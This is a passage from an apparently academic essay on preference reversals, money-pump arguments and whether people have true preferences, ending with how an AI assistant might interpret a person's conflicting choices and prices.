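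A designer who records whether each answer was a choice or a price can fit a separate utility function to each type and see that the two disagree. Without that record, the fitted ranking will depend on how the data were collected. For example, a shop that mostly logs what customers pick and a resale site that mostly logs sellers' asking prices could fit the same model to the same people and recommend different bets.

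## Whether inconsistent preferences are irrational

If preference reversals are irrational, at least one of a person's conflicting answers is a mistake, and a designer might be justified in discarding it. The best-known argument that reversals are irrational uses a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the person but together leave them with the same goods and less money.

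Suppose someone prices the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4 but would rather play the P bet. A trader sells them the $ bet for $6, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for $4. The person again owns no bet, but is $2 poorer, and the trader can start over. To conclude that this person is irrational, we need three premises:

1. The person would really trade at the prices they stated.
2. They judge each trade by itself, without looking ahead or remembering earlier trades.
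3. Losing money this way shows a fault in their preferences.

### Whether people would make the trades

Most experiments ask for a minimum selling price, but the trader needs the person to buy the $ bet, and people offer less as buyers than they ask as sellers. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, collected both kinds of price. On average, people asked £5.39 for a $ bet and £3.49 for a P bet, but would pay only £3.93 for the $ bet. A trader who could use selling prices throughout would make £1.90 per cycle, while one who had to sell the $ bet at the buying price would make 44p. (These averages include people who didn't reverse.)

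The trader can avoid this problem by finding someone who already owns the $ bet. The owner swaps it for the P bet and sells the P bet for $4, so they have given up the $ bet for $4 after refusing to sell it for less than $6. The trader can't repeat this without selling the owner another $ bet, but this outcome still conflicts with the price the owner stated.

A more serious problem is that only about a tenth of the reversals that Tversky and colleagues tested were cycles in direct choice. In most of the others, the person had overpriced the $ bet. If a trader offers such a person the $ bet for $5, they will probably refuse. To pump them, the trader has to ask for a price, hold them to it, and then switch to offering a choice.

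### Lichtenstein's interview

Sarah Lichtenstein tried this on a student who had reversed. The transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic concerns these bets, whose payoffs were in points:

| | Win | Lose | Average result | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 35/36 chance of 400 | 1/36 chance of 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |
| $ bet | 11/36 chance of 1,600 | 25/36 chance of 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |

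The student had chosen the P bet all three times and had no doubts about it. He explained that 400 was the most he could ask for a bet that pays 400, and that 550 was about right for a one-third chance of 1,600. When Lichtenstein pointed out that his prices conflicted with his choices, the student found it strange but had "no qualms".

Lichtenstein then got him to agree to pay 550 points for the $ bet, swap it for the P bet, and sell that for 401, which put her 149 points ahead. He noticed during the trades that he was losing money, laughed, and admitted that his answers didn't fit together, but he couldn't decide which to change. Cutting his price for the $ bet to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't want to part with it for that. He also wouldn't be happier playing the $ bet instead of the P bet. Lichtenstein gave up, saying that she had pushed him as far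 as she could without insulting him.

The trades were imaginary, and this is only one student, but he understood the argument and still endorsed all three answers. The pump shows that he loses points if he trades on all three, but not which one is wrong. He also had a reason not to make the obvious fix of lowering his price for the $ bet. If the bet really is worth 550 points to him, selling it for 399 loses him 151, slightly more than he loses in one round of the pump.

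### Looking ahead

The money pump was originally an argument against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a version from 1955, in which a university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because he values prestige. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more. The dean charges him $20 for each swap as he trades his contract for the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

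If he knows all the offers in advance, he can avoid this by reasoning backwards. He knows that he would pay to swap the associate post for the full professorship, so accepting the associate post would leave him back where he started, but $60 poorer. He therefore swaps only once, paying $20 for the assistant post, which he prefers to his original job.

In response, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, propose a pump that works even on people who look ahead. In this setting, the dean announces these offers in advance:

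| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to settle the matter now | Full professorship, $20 poorer | The dean makes the next offer |
| Take the associate post | Associate post | The dean makes the next offer |
| Take the assistant post | Assistant post | Full professorship, at no cost |

He would accept the assistant post if the dean eventually offered it. Refusing the associate post would therefore leave him with the assistant post, which he likes less, so he would accept the associate post. If he refuses to pay now, then, he will end up with the associate post. He prefers the full professorship to that, even at a cost of $20, so he pays for a contract he could have kept for nothing.

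An older money pump by Rabinowicz also worked on people with foresight, but it assumed they would trust themselves to act rationally even after an irrational choice. The newer pump doesn't need this assumption because each offer the person would accept ends the bargaining.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the forum LessWrong, objects that money pumps rely on people having no memory. This is a good objection to arguments that repeat the same cycle, since most people would notice that they had held the contract before. But it doesn't apply here, because the candidate loses his money at the first offer, before he has anything to remember.

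He could still keep his $20 by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit someone this resolute, but argues that rationality applies to actions one at a time and so doesn't require resoluteness. Gustafsson goes further and rejects resoluteness as a defence of cyclic preferences, because at the last offer the resolute candidate would have to turn down a job he prefers to the one he would keep.

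Another defence is that he should refuse to pay, because paying $20 for a contract he could have had for free is worse than just having the contract and $20 less money. Gustafsson replies that we should describe outcomes this finely only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and argues that in this case it can't.

These pumps are strong arguments against cyclic preferences but much weaker ones against most preference reversals. Suppose the person who prices the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4 already owns the P bet. The trader announces three offers in advance. The person can first pay a penny to keep the P bet, then, if they refuse, swap it for the $ bet, and if they refuse again, swap it for $5. Like most people in the experiment by Tversky and colleagues, this person would choose $5 over either bet, so if they look ahead, they will refuse the first two offers and take the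 $5. They lose nothing, because looking ahead means choosing between final outcomes, and their choices are consistent even though their prices aren't.

### Whether a loss shows a fault

Rabinowicz also questions whether being exploitable proves irrationality, by comparing people with cyclic preferences to people who expect their beliefs to change. Suppose a football fan thinks her team has an even chance of winning, but knows she will be drunk and overconfident tonight. She has a ticket that pays $10 if the team wins. She sells it now for $5 and buys it back tonight for $7. She loses $2 whether or not the team wins, but that doesn't make her present beliefs irrational.

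The comparison with preference reversals is imperfect. The fan loses because her judgement gets worse between the trades, whereas Lichtenstein's student held all his conflicting answers at once. For Gustafsson, a person shows irrationality by paying for something they could have kept for free, however much they lose.

People may have little practical reason to become consistent. Loomes and colleagues point out that consumers rarely meet a transparent money pump outside confidence tricks and can protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated in 1994 that reversals in one earlier experiment cost participants only 0.64 cents per decision.

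Braga objects that Harrison's method probably understates the cost. Harrison assumed that the P bet's price was accurate and that the $ bet was worth the same amount to the person, but someone who chose the P bet may have valued the $ bet far less. Suppose they price the $ bet at $5 and the P bet at $4, but the $ bet is really worth $3 to them. Compared with a true value of $4, they would wrongly keep the $ bet at twice as many of the random offers, and each mistake would cost twice as much on average, so the expected cost is four times as high. Even four times 0.64 cents is less than three cents, which may be too little to justify much thought.

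A money pump is good evidence that a person's answers conflict. It is weak evidence that they would benefit from making those answers agree, because the benefit depends on how often they face such trades and whether they would keep the right answer.

### What people learn from being pumped

In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tested whether people stop reversing when it costs them real money. Participants chose between and priced the bets in six pairs, then did it all again. The experimenters told one group that they could make any trade consistent with its answers, but didn't mention the pump. After each person finished the first run, they put them through one cycle for every pair on which they had reversed, and took the losses out of their $7 stake. These are the results as Braga reports them:

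| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average gap between the two prices, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by 34% in the group that lost money to a money pump and by 11% in the other group. Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after a money pump exploits them. But the exploited group started with more reversals and ended with about as many as the other group, so some of the fall may be chance. After losing money, people in the exploited group still reversed their preferences on more than a quarter of the pairs.

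Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu got a much larger effect in 1990 by using only a money pump. They told 83 people in advance that they would have to make any trades their answers implied, and repeated each pair until the person's choice and prices agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 cycles to stop. Sixteen people reversed on the second pair and 7 on the third, and none of those 7 had reversed on the first.

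Braga notes that nobody in this experiment had any chance of playing the bets. The only way to lose was to give inconsistent answers. Someone who picked a bet at random and gave it the higher price would do just as well as someone who thought hard about which bet they wanted. The experiment therefore shows that people quickly learn to avoid losing, but not that they learn what the bets are worth to them.

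Loomes and colleagues describe experiments by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and others in which people did not return to their old prices once the threat was gone. This suggests that they weren't only protecting themselves. The effect carried over to imaginary lotteries that no trader could exploit, including chances of seeing a grizzly bear. Teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples also worked, without any real losses.

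People became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the $ bet. They may have been correcting an error, since overpricing the $ bet accounts for most reversals. But lowering that price was also the easiest way to protect themselves, because the P bet's price is usually close to its prize already and has little room to rise. People could easily keep asking less for long shots out of habit after the threat was gone.

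The best evidence that people can correct an error comes from experiments without a money pump. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) let people watch the lotteries being played before making any decisions, and the reversals disappeared. Nobody had punished the participants for inconsistency, so they weren't protecting themselves from further punishment. They may instead have learned what a small chance of a large prize is like.

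Peter Bohm's 1994 study of delayed payments, which Braga describes, supports the same conclusion. Participants chose between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher, while fewer than 15% of those who chose the later payment priced the earlier one higher. Among 32 finance students bidding real money, the corresponding rates were 15% and 18%. These students could calculate that waiting a year earned them 20% and compare that with a bank's interest rate. The experiment doesn't show that people would be as consistent with options that have no market rate.

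### What people learn from repeated markets

Most people buy and sell without anyone deliberately exploiting their inconsistencies, so repeated auctions are a more realistic test. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, auctioned bets in groups of five. Each person named the lowest price they would accept for their bet. Whoever named the lowest sold their bet for the second-lowest price, and the other four played theirs. The group repeated this five times for each bet, learning the results as they went, and then each person chose between the two bets. Other participants priced the bets five times individually, with random offers.

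For people whose pay depended on their results, the table gives predicted reversals as a share of P-bet choices and unpredicted reversals as a share of $-bet choices.

| | Predicted, first price | Unpredicted, first price | Predicted, fifth price | Unpredicted, fifth price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 75% | 8% | 28% | 33% |
| Individual pricing | 73% | 11% | 40% | 0% |

Cox and Grether conclude that after five auctions, people's prices generally agree with their choices. But their percentages imply that predicted reversals in the auction fell from 27 to 10, while unpredicted reversals rose from 2 to 8. If people were only correcting mistakes, both kinds should have become rarer. The numbers are small, but they suggest that something else was lowering the price of the $ bet.

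One likely cause is that people adjust their prices towards the last market price, which Loomes and colleagues call shaping. The market price in this auction was the second-lowest of five, so following it meant asking less. Shaping lowers prices for the $ bet more because people's prices for it vary more widely. MacDonald and Huth (1989), in *Individual valuation, market valuation, and the preference reversal phenomenon*, also found that reversals became smaller in dollar terms over repeated second-price auctions, possibly for the same reason.

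Loomes and colleagues removed this bias by using the median price. They put 175 students into 33 groups and ran each auction six times, using two bets: a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4. With selling prices, predicted reversals fell from 49 to 42 but unpredicted ones rose from 10 to 19, so the total barely changed. With buying prices, predicted reversals went from 39 to 41 and unpredicted ones from 10 to 12.

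The average gap between the students' selling and buying prices for the $ bet fell from £1.46 to 53p, perhaps because they learned that holding out for more money didn't help. But people in an auction see only the price and whether they traded, which doesn't show them that their prices conflict with their choices.

### Having no ranking

The money pump is an even weaker argument against incomplete preferences. Suppose someone can't rank the P bet and the $ bet, and adding a penny to either bet or subtracting one doesn't change that. She owns the P bet, swaps it for the $ bet, and then swaps that for the P bet minus a penny. She has lost a penny without ever trading a bet for one she liked less.

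Unlike the candidate with cyclic preferences, she has no preference that requires her to make either trade. She may well stop after the first, in which case the trader has only exchanged one bet for another. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing. He also thinks her first trade is plausibly irrational, because it gives up the P bet and she may later accept something worse. If she refuses that trade, she loses nothing and still doesn't have to rank the two bets.

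She could also make it a rule to refuse any option worse than one she has already given up. She would then make the first swap but not the second. Gustafsson objects that the P bet is a sunk cost once she has given it up, and that only the options still available should matter.

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that rationality requires completeness. One of his principles is that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the person's beliefs or preferences are already irrational. Rabinowicz offers a counterexample in which a person is undecided between two rankings. One puts the $ bet above the P bet, and the other puts even the P bet minus a penny above the $ bet. If the person swaps the P bet for the $ bet, and then the $ bet for the P bet minus a penny, each swap is an improvement by one ranking, but the final result is worse than the starting point by both.

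Gustafsson replies that a rule against the whole series of trades is useless if it never forbids a particular trade. But the person could apply the rule at the second trade by considering what she has already given up. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether past trades should count. Someone who wants to avoid wasting money has a good reason to count them, and remembering one earlier trade is much easier than ranking every pair of options.

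In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi held that a person may have to choose before resolving a conflict between their values. His theory allows them to take any option that is best according to at least one of the utility functions they haven't ruled out. If several options pass this test, they can use a secondary consideration, such as safety, to decide between them.

This can explain a preference reversal. Suppose a person is offered a P bet with a 97% chance of $4 and a $ bet with a 31% chance of $16, and hasn't decided between the contingent weighting model's two utility functions, which have exponents of 0.7 and 0.95.

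| | Worth according to the cautious function | Worth according to the bolder function |
|---|---|---|
| P bet | $3.83 | $3.87 |
| $ bet | $3.00 | $4.66 |

The two functions rank the bets in opposite orders, so the person chooses the safer one, the P bet. When asked for a price, they name the smallest sum that is worth at least as much as the bet under both functions, which is $3.87 for the P bet and $4.66 for the $ bet. Their prices reverse the order of their choice, even though they never ranked the $ bet above the P bet. The account also explains why many people who put a high price on the $ bet will still take a smaller sure sum instead. Only one of the functions ranks $4 above the $ bet, so the person takes the safer option, the $4.

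The obvious reply is that $4.66 is then not their minimum selling price. They would take $4 in a straight choice, but they will miss out on a random offer of $4 because they asked for more. Levi's approach can make choosing the P bet reasonable, but it doesn't make $4.66 an accurate answer to the question. At best, $4.66 is the smallest sum they are sure is enough.

The account also does not easily explain the very high prices in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, where people valued the $ bet well above its average payoff of £12.50. To explain these prices as caution about selling, we would have to assume that many people seriously entertained a risk-seeking utility function, even though they usually chose the safer bet. Unresolved conflict may explain moderate reversals, but overpricing better explains reversals with prices this high.

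### The person and the AI

The case for making an AI coherent is separate from the case for making the person it serves coherent. A person who trades a few times a year can tolerate some inconsistency, and will probably notice if a trader keeps selling them the same bet. An AI that buys and sells on their behalf might trade thousands of times a day with other programs that search for such inconsistencies. If it is instructed to buy the $ bet for up to $6, swap it for the P bet whenever possible, and sell the P bet for $4, it could lose all the money in the person's account before they checked the balance.

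The designer can prevent this without giving the AI a complete ranking. For example, the AI could keep a record of its trades and refuse any that would leave the person with the same goods and less money than before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that rationality doesn't require the global coherence of expected utility theory, and that AI systems don't have to be designed to have it. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but don't fit a single utility function.

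A coherent AI can also serve an inconsistent person badly. If its utility function comes only from the prices that Lichtenstein's student stated, it will always choose the $ bet for him. Its decisions would be consistent and no trader could money-pump it, but he would keep getting the bet he said he would be less happy to play.

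## Whether people have true preferences beneath their inconsistent answers

Lichtenstein's student gave conflicting answers about the P bet and the $ bet, and an assistant acting for him would have to favour one answer over the other. This would be easier if he had an underlying preference, a stable ranking of the two bets that he held before anyone asked and reported with some error. The assistant could then try to work out which answer was closer to that ranking. It can't choose this way if he has no such ranking, because there is nothing to compare the answers with.

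In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes a 1990 passage in which Tversky and Richard Thaler compare three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. Similarly, people might have preferences but misreport them, as they can misreport their body temperature. The second calls pitches as they are, and people might simply know their preferences, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and people might form a preference only when someone asks for it. Reversals are hard to explain if people simply know which bet they prefer, so the serious dispute is between the first and third views.

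### Discovered preferences

Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit preference reversals, argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people have underlying preferences. According to Sugden's summary in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is that everyone has coherent preferences, but various biases affect what people do in unfamiliar tasks. Under this hypothesis, people with enough practice and enough at stake arrive at "considered choices" that reflect a stable ranking.

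Everyday experience makes it plausible that people have true preferences beneath their inconsistent answers. Someone who orders badly on their first night in a foreign country may still have settled tastes in food, and after a week they will order well. Experiments also support the idea. Preference reversals disappeared when people watched lotteries being played before deciding, and mostly disappeared among finance students bidding real money for delayed payments.

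Sugden and his colleagues, however, tested the hypothesis around the turn of the century and found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience, sometimes in markets. If defenders of the hypothesis don't say in advance how much practice is enough, they can always reply that the participants needed more, and no experiment could count against it.

People whose answers settle down may have learned something other than their own preferences. Someone who lowers her price for the $ bet over repeated auctions may have discovered what the bet is worth to her, or she may have copied the market price.

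Kahneman raised a deeper objection in 1996, that Plott used psychology to explain mistakes but treated correct answers as if they needed no explanation. He drew a comparison with eyesight. People use blur as a sign of distance, which makes them overestimate distances in fog but helps them judge distances accurately on other days. Similarly, whatever leads people to overprice the $ bet may also produce their sensible prices. If so, we can't expect to remove the bias and find an intact preference underneath.

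Kahneman was once closer to Plott's view. In 1979, he and Tversky wrote that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Sugden points out that they offered no evidence for this and suspects it was a tactical concession to economists.

### Constructed preferences

Slovic argues that when options are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct their preferences while answering rather than reading them from a "master list". They may, for example, start from a prominent number and adjust it, ignore small differences, or look for a reason to justify picking one option.

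In an experiment Paul Slovic published in 1975, participants first adjusted pairs of options, such as a faster typist and a more accurate one, until the two seemed equally good to them. In a later session, they chose between the options they had matched. If they had really been indifferent, their choices should have split about evenly. Instead, they tended to choose whichever option was better on the more important feature, such as the more accurate typist.

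The same thing happens when lives are at stake. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

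The case that people construct their preferences when asked is strongest when they have never had to make the trade-off before. Julie Irwin and her colleagues asked people in 1993 to compare an improvement in air quality with a better computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler, whereas a computer brings shop prices to mind. It seems unlikely that anyone had already decided how much cleaner air a better computer was worth.

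This does not mean that people answer at random. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, most people's choices fitted a single ranking. And no one needs to construct a preference for $5 over $4. Slovic's argument is about hard trade-offs, and a person could have underlying preferences about many things but none between clean air and computers.

If he is right, surveys of this kind can't simply record preferences. Slovic and two colleagues proposed that the people who run them should act as "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", by helping respondents break the problem into parts and weigh each one.

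### Relying only on choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid the question of whether a person has a true ranking. They argue that her choices should guide anyone acting on her behalf because they are her choices, whatever caused them. They count one option as better than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available.

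To apply this, we have to separate the options from the circumstances in which she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else decides for her. A red car is still red if a friend picks it, so the colour is part of the option. But "chosen by me on Tuesday" stops being true if the friend chooses, so it is a circumstance. The method of asking is also a circumstance, so we can't treat "the P bet, when choosing" and "the P bet, when pricing" as different options.

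Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but would sell the P bet for no less than $3.50 and the $ bet for no less than $5. If the experimenter then gives her whichever bet she priced higher, as Tversky and colleagues sometimes did, she gets the $ bet. She has now picked each bet when the other was available, so neither counts as better, no matter how many more choices she makes.

The criterion still ranks many other pairs. We can treat her prices as decisions about whether to take various sums for each bet, and compare them with the sums she accepts in direct choices:

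| | Lowest sum she takes in a direct choice | Lowest sum implied by her price | Sums the criterion can't rank against the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | $3.70 | $3.50 | $3.50 up to $3.70 |
| $ bet | $3.60 | $5 | $3.60 up to $5 |

She is better off with $6 than with the $ bet, and better off with the $ bet than with $3. We can't rank $4 against the $ bet, because she would choose $4 over the bet but priced the bet at more than $4.

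This criterion can leave pairs unranked, but it never produces a cycle. If it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A, a person could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would be worse than another. Since the person does choose something, at least one of those rankings must be missing. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, someone offered two options at a time picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, but picks A when all three are available. The criterion ranks A above B and B above C, but it leaves A and C unranked because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

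Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs than theirs. But a single odd answer can remove a ranking. They concede that if we counted choices made in every conceivable circumstance, conflicts might be so common that choices would be almost useless as a guide.

They therefore allow an analyst to discard some answers, such as those from someone who was confused or manipulated. The P bet is better if the analyst discards this person's prices, and the $ bet is better if the analyst discards her choice. This avoids the question of what she truly prefers, but the analyst now needs to know which answer to discard.

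### The rational agent inside the shell

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised economists who try to correct people's choices in this way. They argued that these economists picture a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and try to undo the distortion. According to Sugden, these economists simply assume that coherent preferences exist and then judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences.

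Suppose a diner takes whichever comes first on the counter, cake or fruit. She might do this even though she knows everything relevant about both and reasons perfectly well, in which case there would be no error to correct. We could say that one arrangement distorts her preference only if we already knew what she preferred.

Kahneman disagreed in an email exchange that Sugden later published. He accepted that choices depend on context, but argued that people often prefer to choose in one context rather than another. Most people would say that they express their "true self" better when they are calm and have time to think. Someone who saves nothing may feel that their true self wants to save. On this view, the person decides which answer counts, rather than the economist.

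People are less willing to buy a theatre ticket if they have just lost one they had already paid for than if they have lost the same amount in cash. Kahneman informally asked people about both situations in a row. Those who heard about the lost ticket first often switched to buying when they heard about the lost cash, while those who heard about the cash first said they would buy in both cases. People seemed to trust the answer they gave when they thought about the loss as money.

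Kahneman admitted that pointing out an inconsistency doesn't always reveal which answer people truly prefer. When he showed people their conflicting answers about a disease that threatens 600 people, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed truer to them. He concluded that the true self can have incomplete preferences, some of which may conflict.

Sugden replied that where Kahneman's approach works, the person still has a consistent preference beneath her choices, even if only about that one problem. The approach requires people to have stable views about which context reveals their true self, and those views must not depend on context. Sugden doubts that such views are common. The disagreement is mostly empirical, and an informal observation about theatre tickets can't settle it.

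Preference reversals provide examples for both sides. Some of the people Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed readily changed an answer, which suggests they trusted the other one more. By Kahneman's own test, the student who couldn't decide which answer to change may have had no true preference between the two bets.

### Oprea's riskless lotteries

We could discard some answers more confidently if we could show that they were mistakes. This is difficult with bets, because almost any price could reflect somebody's taste for risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) avoids this problem by removing the risk.

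Participants valued sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and ten were empty. A lottery on this set paid the contents of one box opened at random. What Oprea calls a mirror paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Because the mirror carries no risk, no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at anything other than $22.50.

With lotteries, people tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and they do the opposite with losses. Oprea's 184 main participants did this too, and the pattern was 97% as strong for riskless mirrors as for lotteries. They also gave losses more weight than gains, and this effect was 80% as strong for mirrors. Participants who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Switching from a list of choices to Becker, DeGroot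 and Marschak's procedure changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

Oprea concludes that people's valuations of lotteries often reflect the shortcuts they use when something is hard to value, and are a poor guide to their taste for risk. He did not study preference reversals, but most of them occur because people overprice the $ bet, which offers a small chance of a large prize. If people also overprice a guaranteed payment of a tenth of $25, it is harder to defend their price for the $ bet as a taste for gambling.

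On the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn describes a reanalysis he did with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. They found that 75% of Oprea's participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median person valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. Many participants also seemed confused later on, with 21% giving incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

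Simonsohn argues that careless answers alone can produce the pattern. Suppose 80 people out of 100 correctly value the 10% mirror at $2.50 and the 90% mirror at $22.50, while the other 20 carelessly pick a number at random between zero and $25. The random answers average about $12.50, so the overall averages are about $4.50 and $20.50. These averages make people seem to overvalue the small share and undervalue the large one, even though most people valued both correctly and the medians are still $2.50 and $22.50.

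Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that using the median hides real errors. Among people who got every question right, the pattern still appears in the average valuation of mirrors, about three quarters of the errors go in the expected direction, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remains. He adds that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along.

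The three-quarters figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If someone picks a value for the 10% mirror at random from the whole scale, it will be too high nine times out of ten. Simonsohn suggests that the correlation could also arise because careless people are careless in both tasks. Studies of simple choices avoid the problem with the scale, but their results conflict. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, while Wu found large differences.

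Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested this way of identifying mistakes in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They studied caution over small stakes and a pattern related to Allais's example, in which people's choice between two gambles changes when both chances of winning shrink in proportion. Both patterns were strong in risky tasks but became much weaker in riskless tasks once people understood that there was no risk. So a pattern that also appears in riskless tasks isn't necessarily a mistake in risky ones, because some people may have misunderstood the riskless version.

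Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because the options were nearly equal, even when they didn't think they could have chosen better. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, add that people can be unsure of their best decision partly because they are unsure of their own preferences.

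The price people give for the $ bet is a poor measure of what it is worth to them, whether they overprice it because they use a shortcut or because they answer carelessly. But that doesn't necessarily mean that choosing the P bet reflects their true preferences. Slovic makes the same point about the word "overpricing", which describes a gap between prices and choices without implying that the choices reflect true preferences.

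Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding and notes that Kahneman and Tversky had always considered these patterns irrational. He recommends measuring such biases and subtracting them from people's answers to recover their "true tastes". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to this sort of correction. The subtraction produces a number even if the person had no true taste for it to measure.

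### Whether one method deserves more trust

One argument for trusting choices over prices is that people see both options when they choose. But Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable. Separate evaluation has the weakness shown in the CD player example, while people who see two options together may give too much weight to a difference that will hardly affect them later.

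Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, gives the example of Chad, who has to choose between his marriage and a new relationship. The marriage appeals to him and the new relationship doesn't when he considers each on its own. But the new relationship seems endearingly quirky next to his mundane marriage, so he chooses it. Once the marriage is over, he has nothing to contrast the relationship with, and it loses its appeal.

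Jian points out that comparisons distorted like this can still be complete and transitive. A utility function could fit all of Chad's comparisons and still assign the highest utility to the option he will regret. So coherent answers don't necessarily reflect what someone really wants.

Separate evaluation is no better as a general rule, since it led people to pay less for a dinnerware set with seven more usable pieces than another set. Sunstein thinks the right method depends on the purpose. Separate evaluation may suit a shopper, who will use what she buys without the alternative beside it, but an employer who wants to avoid discrimination has good reason to compare candidates side by side.

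People are told the chances and prizes whether they evaluate the P bet and the $ bet separately or together. Unlike the shoppers looking at CD players, they learn no new facts by comparing the two, so the claim that joint evaluation provides more information is a weak reason to trust their choices.

### What evidence would favour each view

Stable answers don't show that someone has an underlying preference, because a preference she constructs in the same way whenever she is asked should also be stable. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants priced similar $ bets very consistently, although their prices had little to do with their choices. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a more extreme case from work by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. Drawing attention to an arbitrary number changes how people value things, but their valuations remain consistent with each other as long as the number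 stays the same. Anyone who saw only one session could fit a utility function to the answers and mistake it for the person's true preferences.

A better test would show different numbers to similar groups and then let them practise with real payoffs, without seeing one another's prices. If the groups ended up with the same ranking, that result would favour Plott's view. If each group settled near the number it was first shown, that result would favour Slovic's.

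Agreement across methods is stronger evidence if the methods have different biases. We can measure this agreement with Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, because including a new method can remove rankings but never add any. We could start with choices, then add prices in money, then values stated as probabilities. If most rankings remain after each addition, the person probably has underlying preferences about those pairs. If few remain, she probably constructs most of her answers. The pairs would have to be typical of the decisions she faces. Experimenters who study reversals pick options of nearly equal value, so their results exaggerate how often methods disagree.

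The answers people endorse after reflection need a similar check. Oprea cites two recent papers in which people wanted to follow the axioms of expected utility theory but broke them when choosing. That suggests their inconsistencies were mistakes, but someone who wants to be consistent still has to decide whether to change her choice or her price. Experimenters could show people both of their answers, vary which one comes first, and ask which they would keep. If people settled on the same answer regardless of the order, as Kahneman thought they did with theatre tickets, that would be good evidence of an underlying preference.

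If the order decided the outcome, people would be constructing a preference as they reflected, though it might still be the best one to act on. Slovic thinks a constructed preference can be legitimate if the person has thought it through.

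## What an AI can learn from inconsistent answers

Most AI systems learn about people from records of what they chose, bought or rated. These systems rarely get to show someone two conflicting answers and ask which one to keep. Even with many records, a good learning method can't identify the preferences behind them without assumptions about how people make mistakes, because different preferences combined with different mistakes can produce the same answers.

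### One reversal, three readings

Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but sets a minimum selling price of $3.80 for the P bet and $5 for the $ bet. This person now owns the $ bet, and their AI assistant could swap it for the P bet at no cost. Whether it should do so depends on how it interprets the answers:

| Reading | What the person prefers | How they answer | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
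| Biased pricing | The P bet | They choose what they prefer, but large prizes inflate their prices | Swap |
| Biased choosing | The $ bet | Their prices are accurate, but they play safe when choosing | Keep the $ bet |
| No preference | Neither | They go by the odds when choosing and by the prize when pricing | Do whatever is less trouble |

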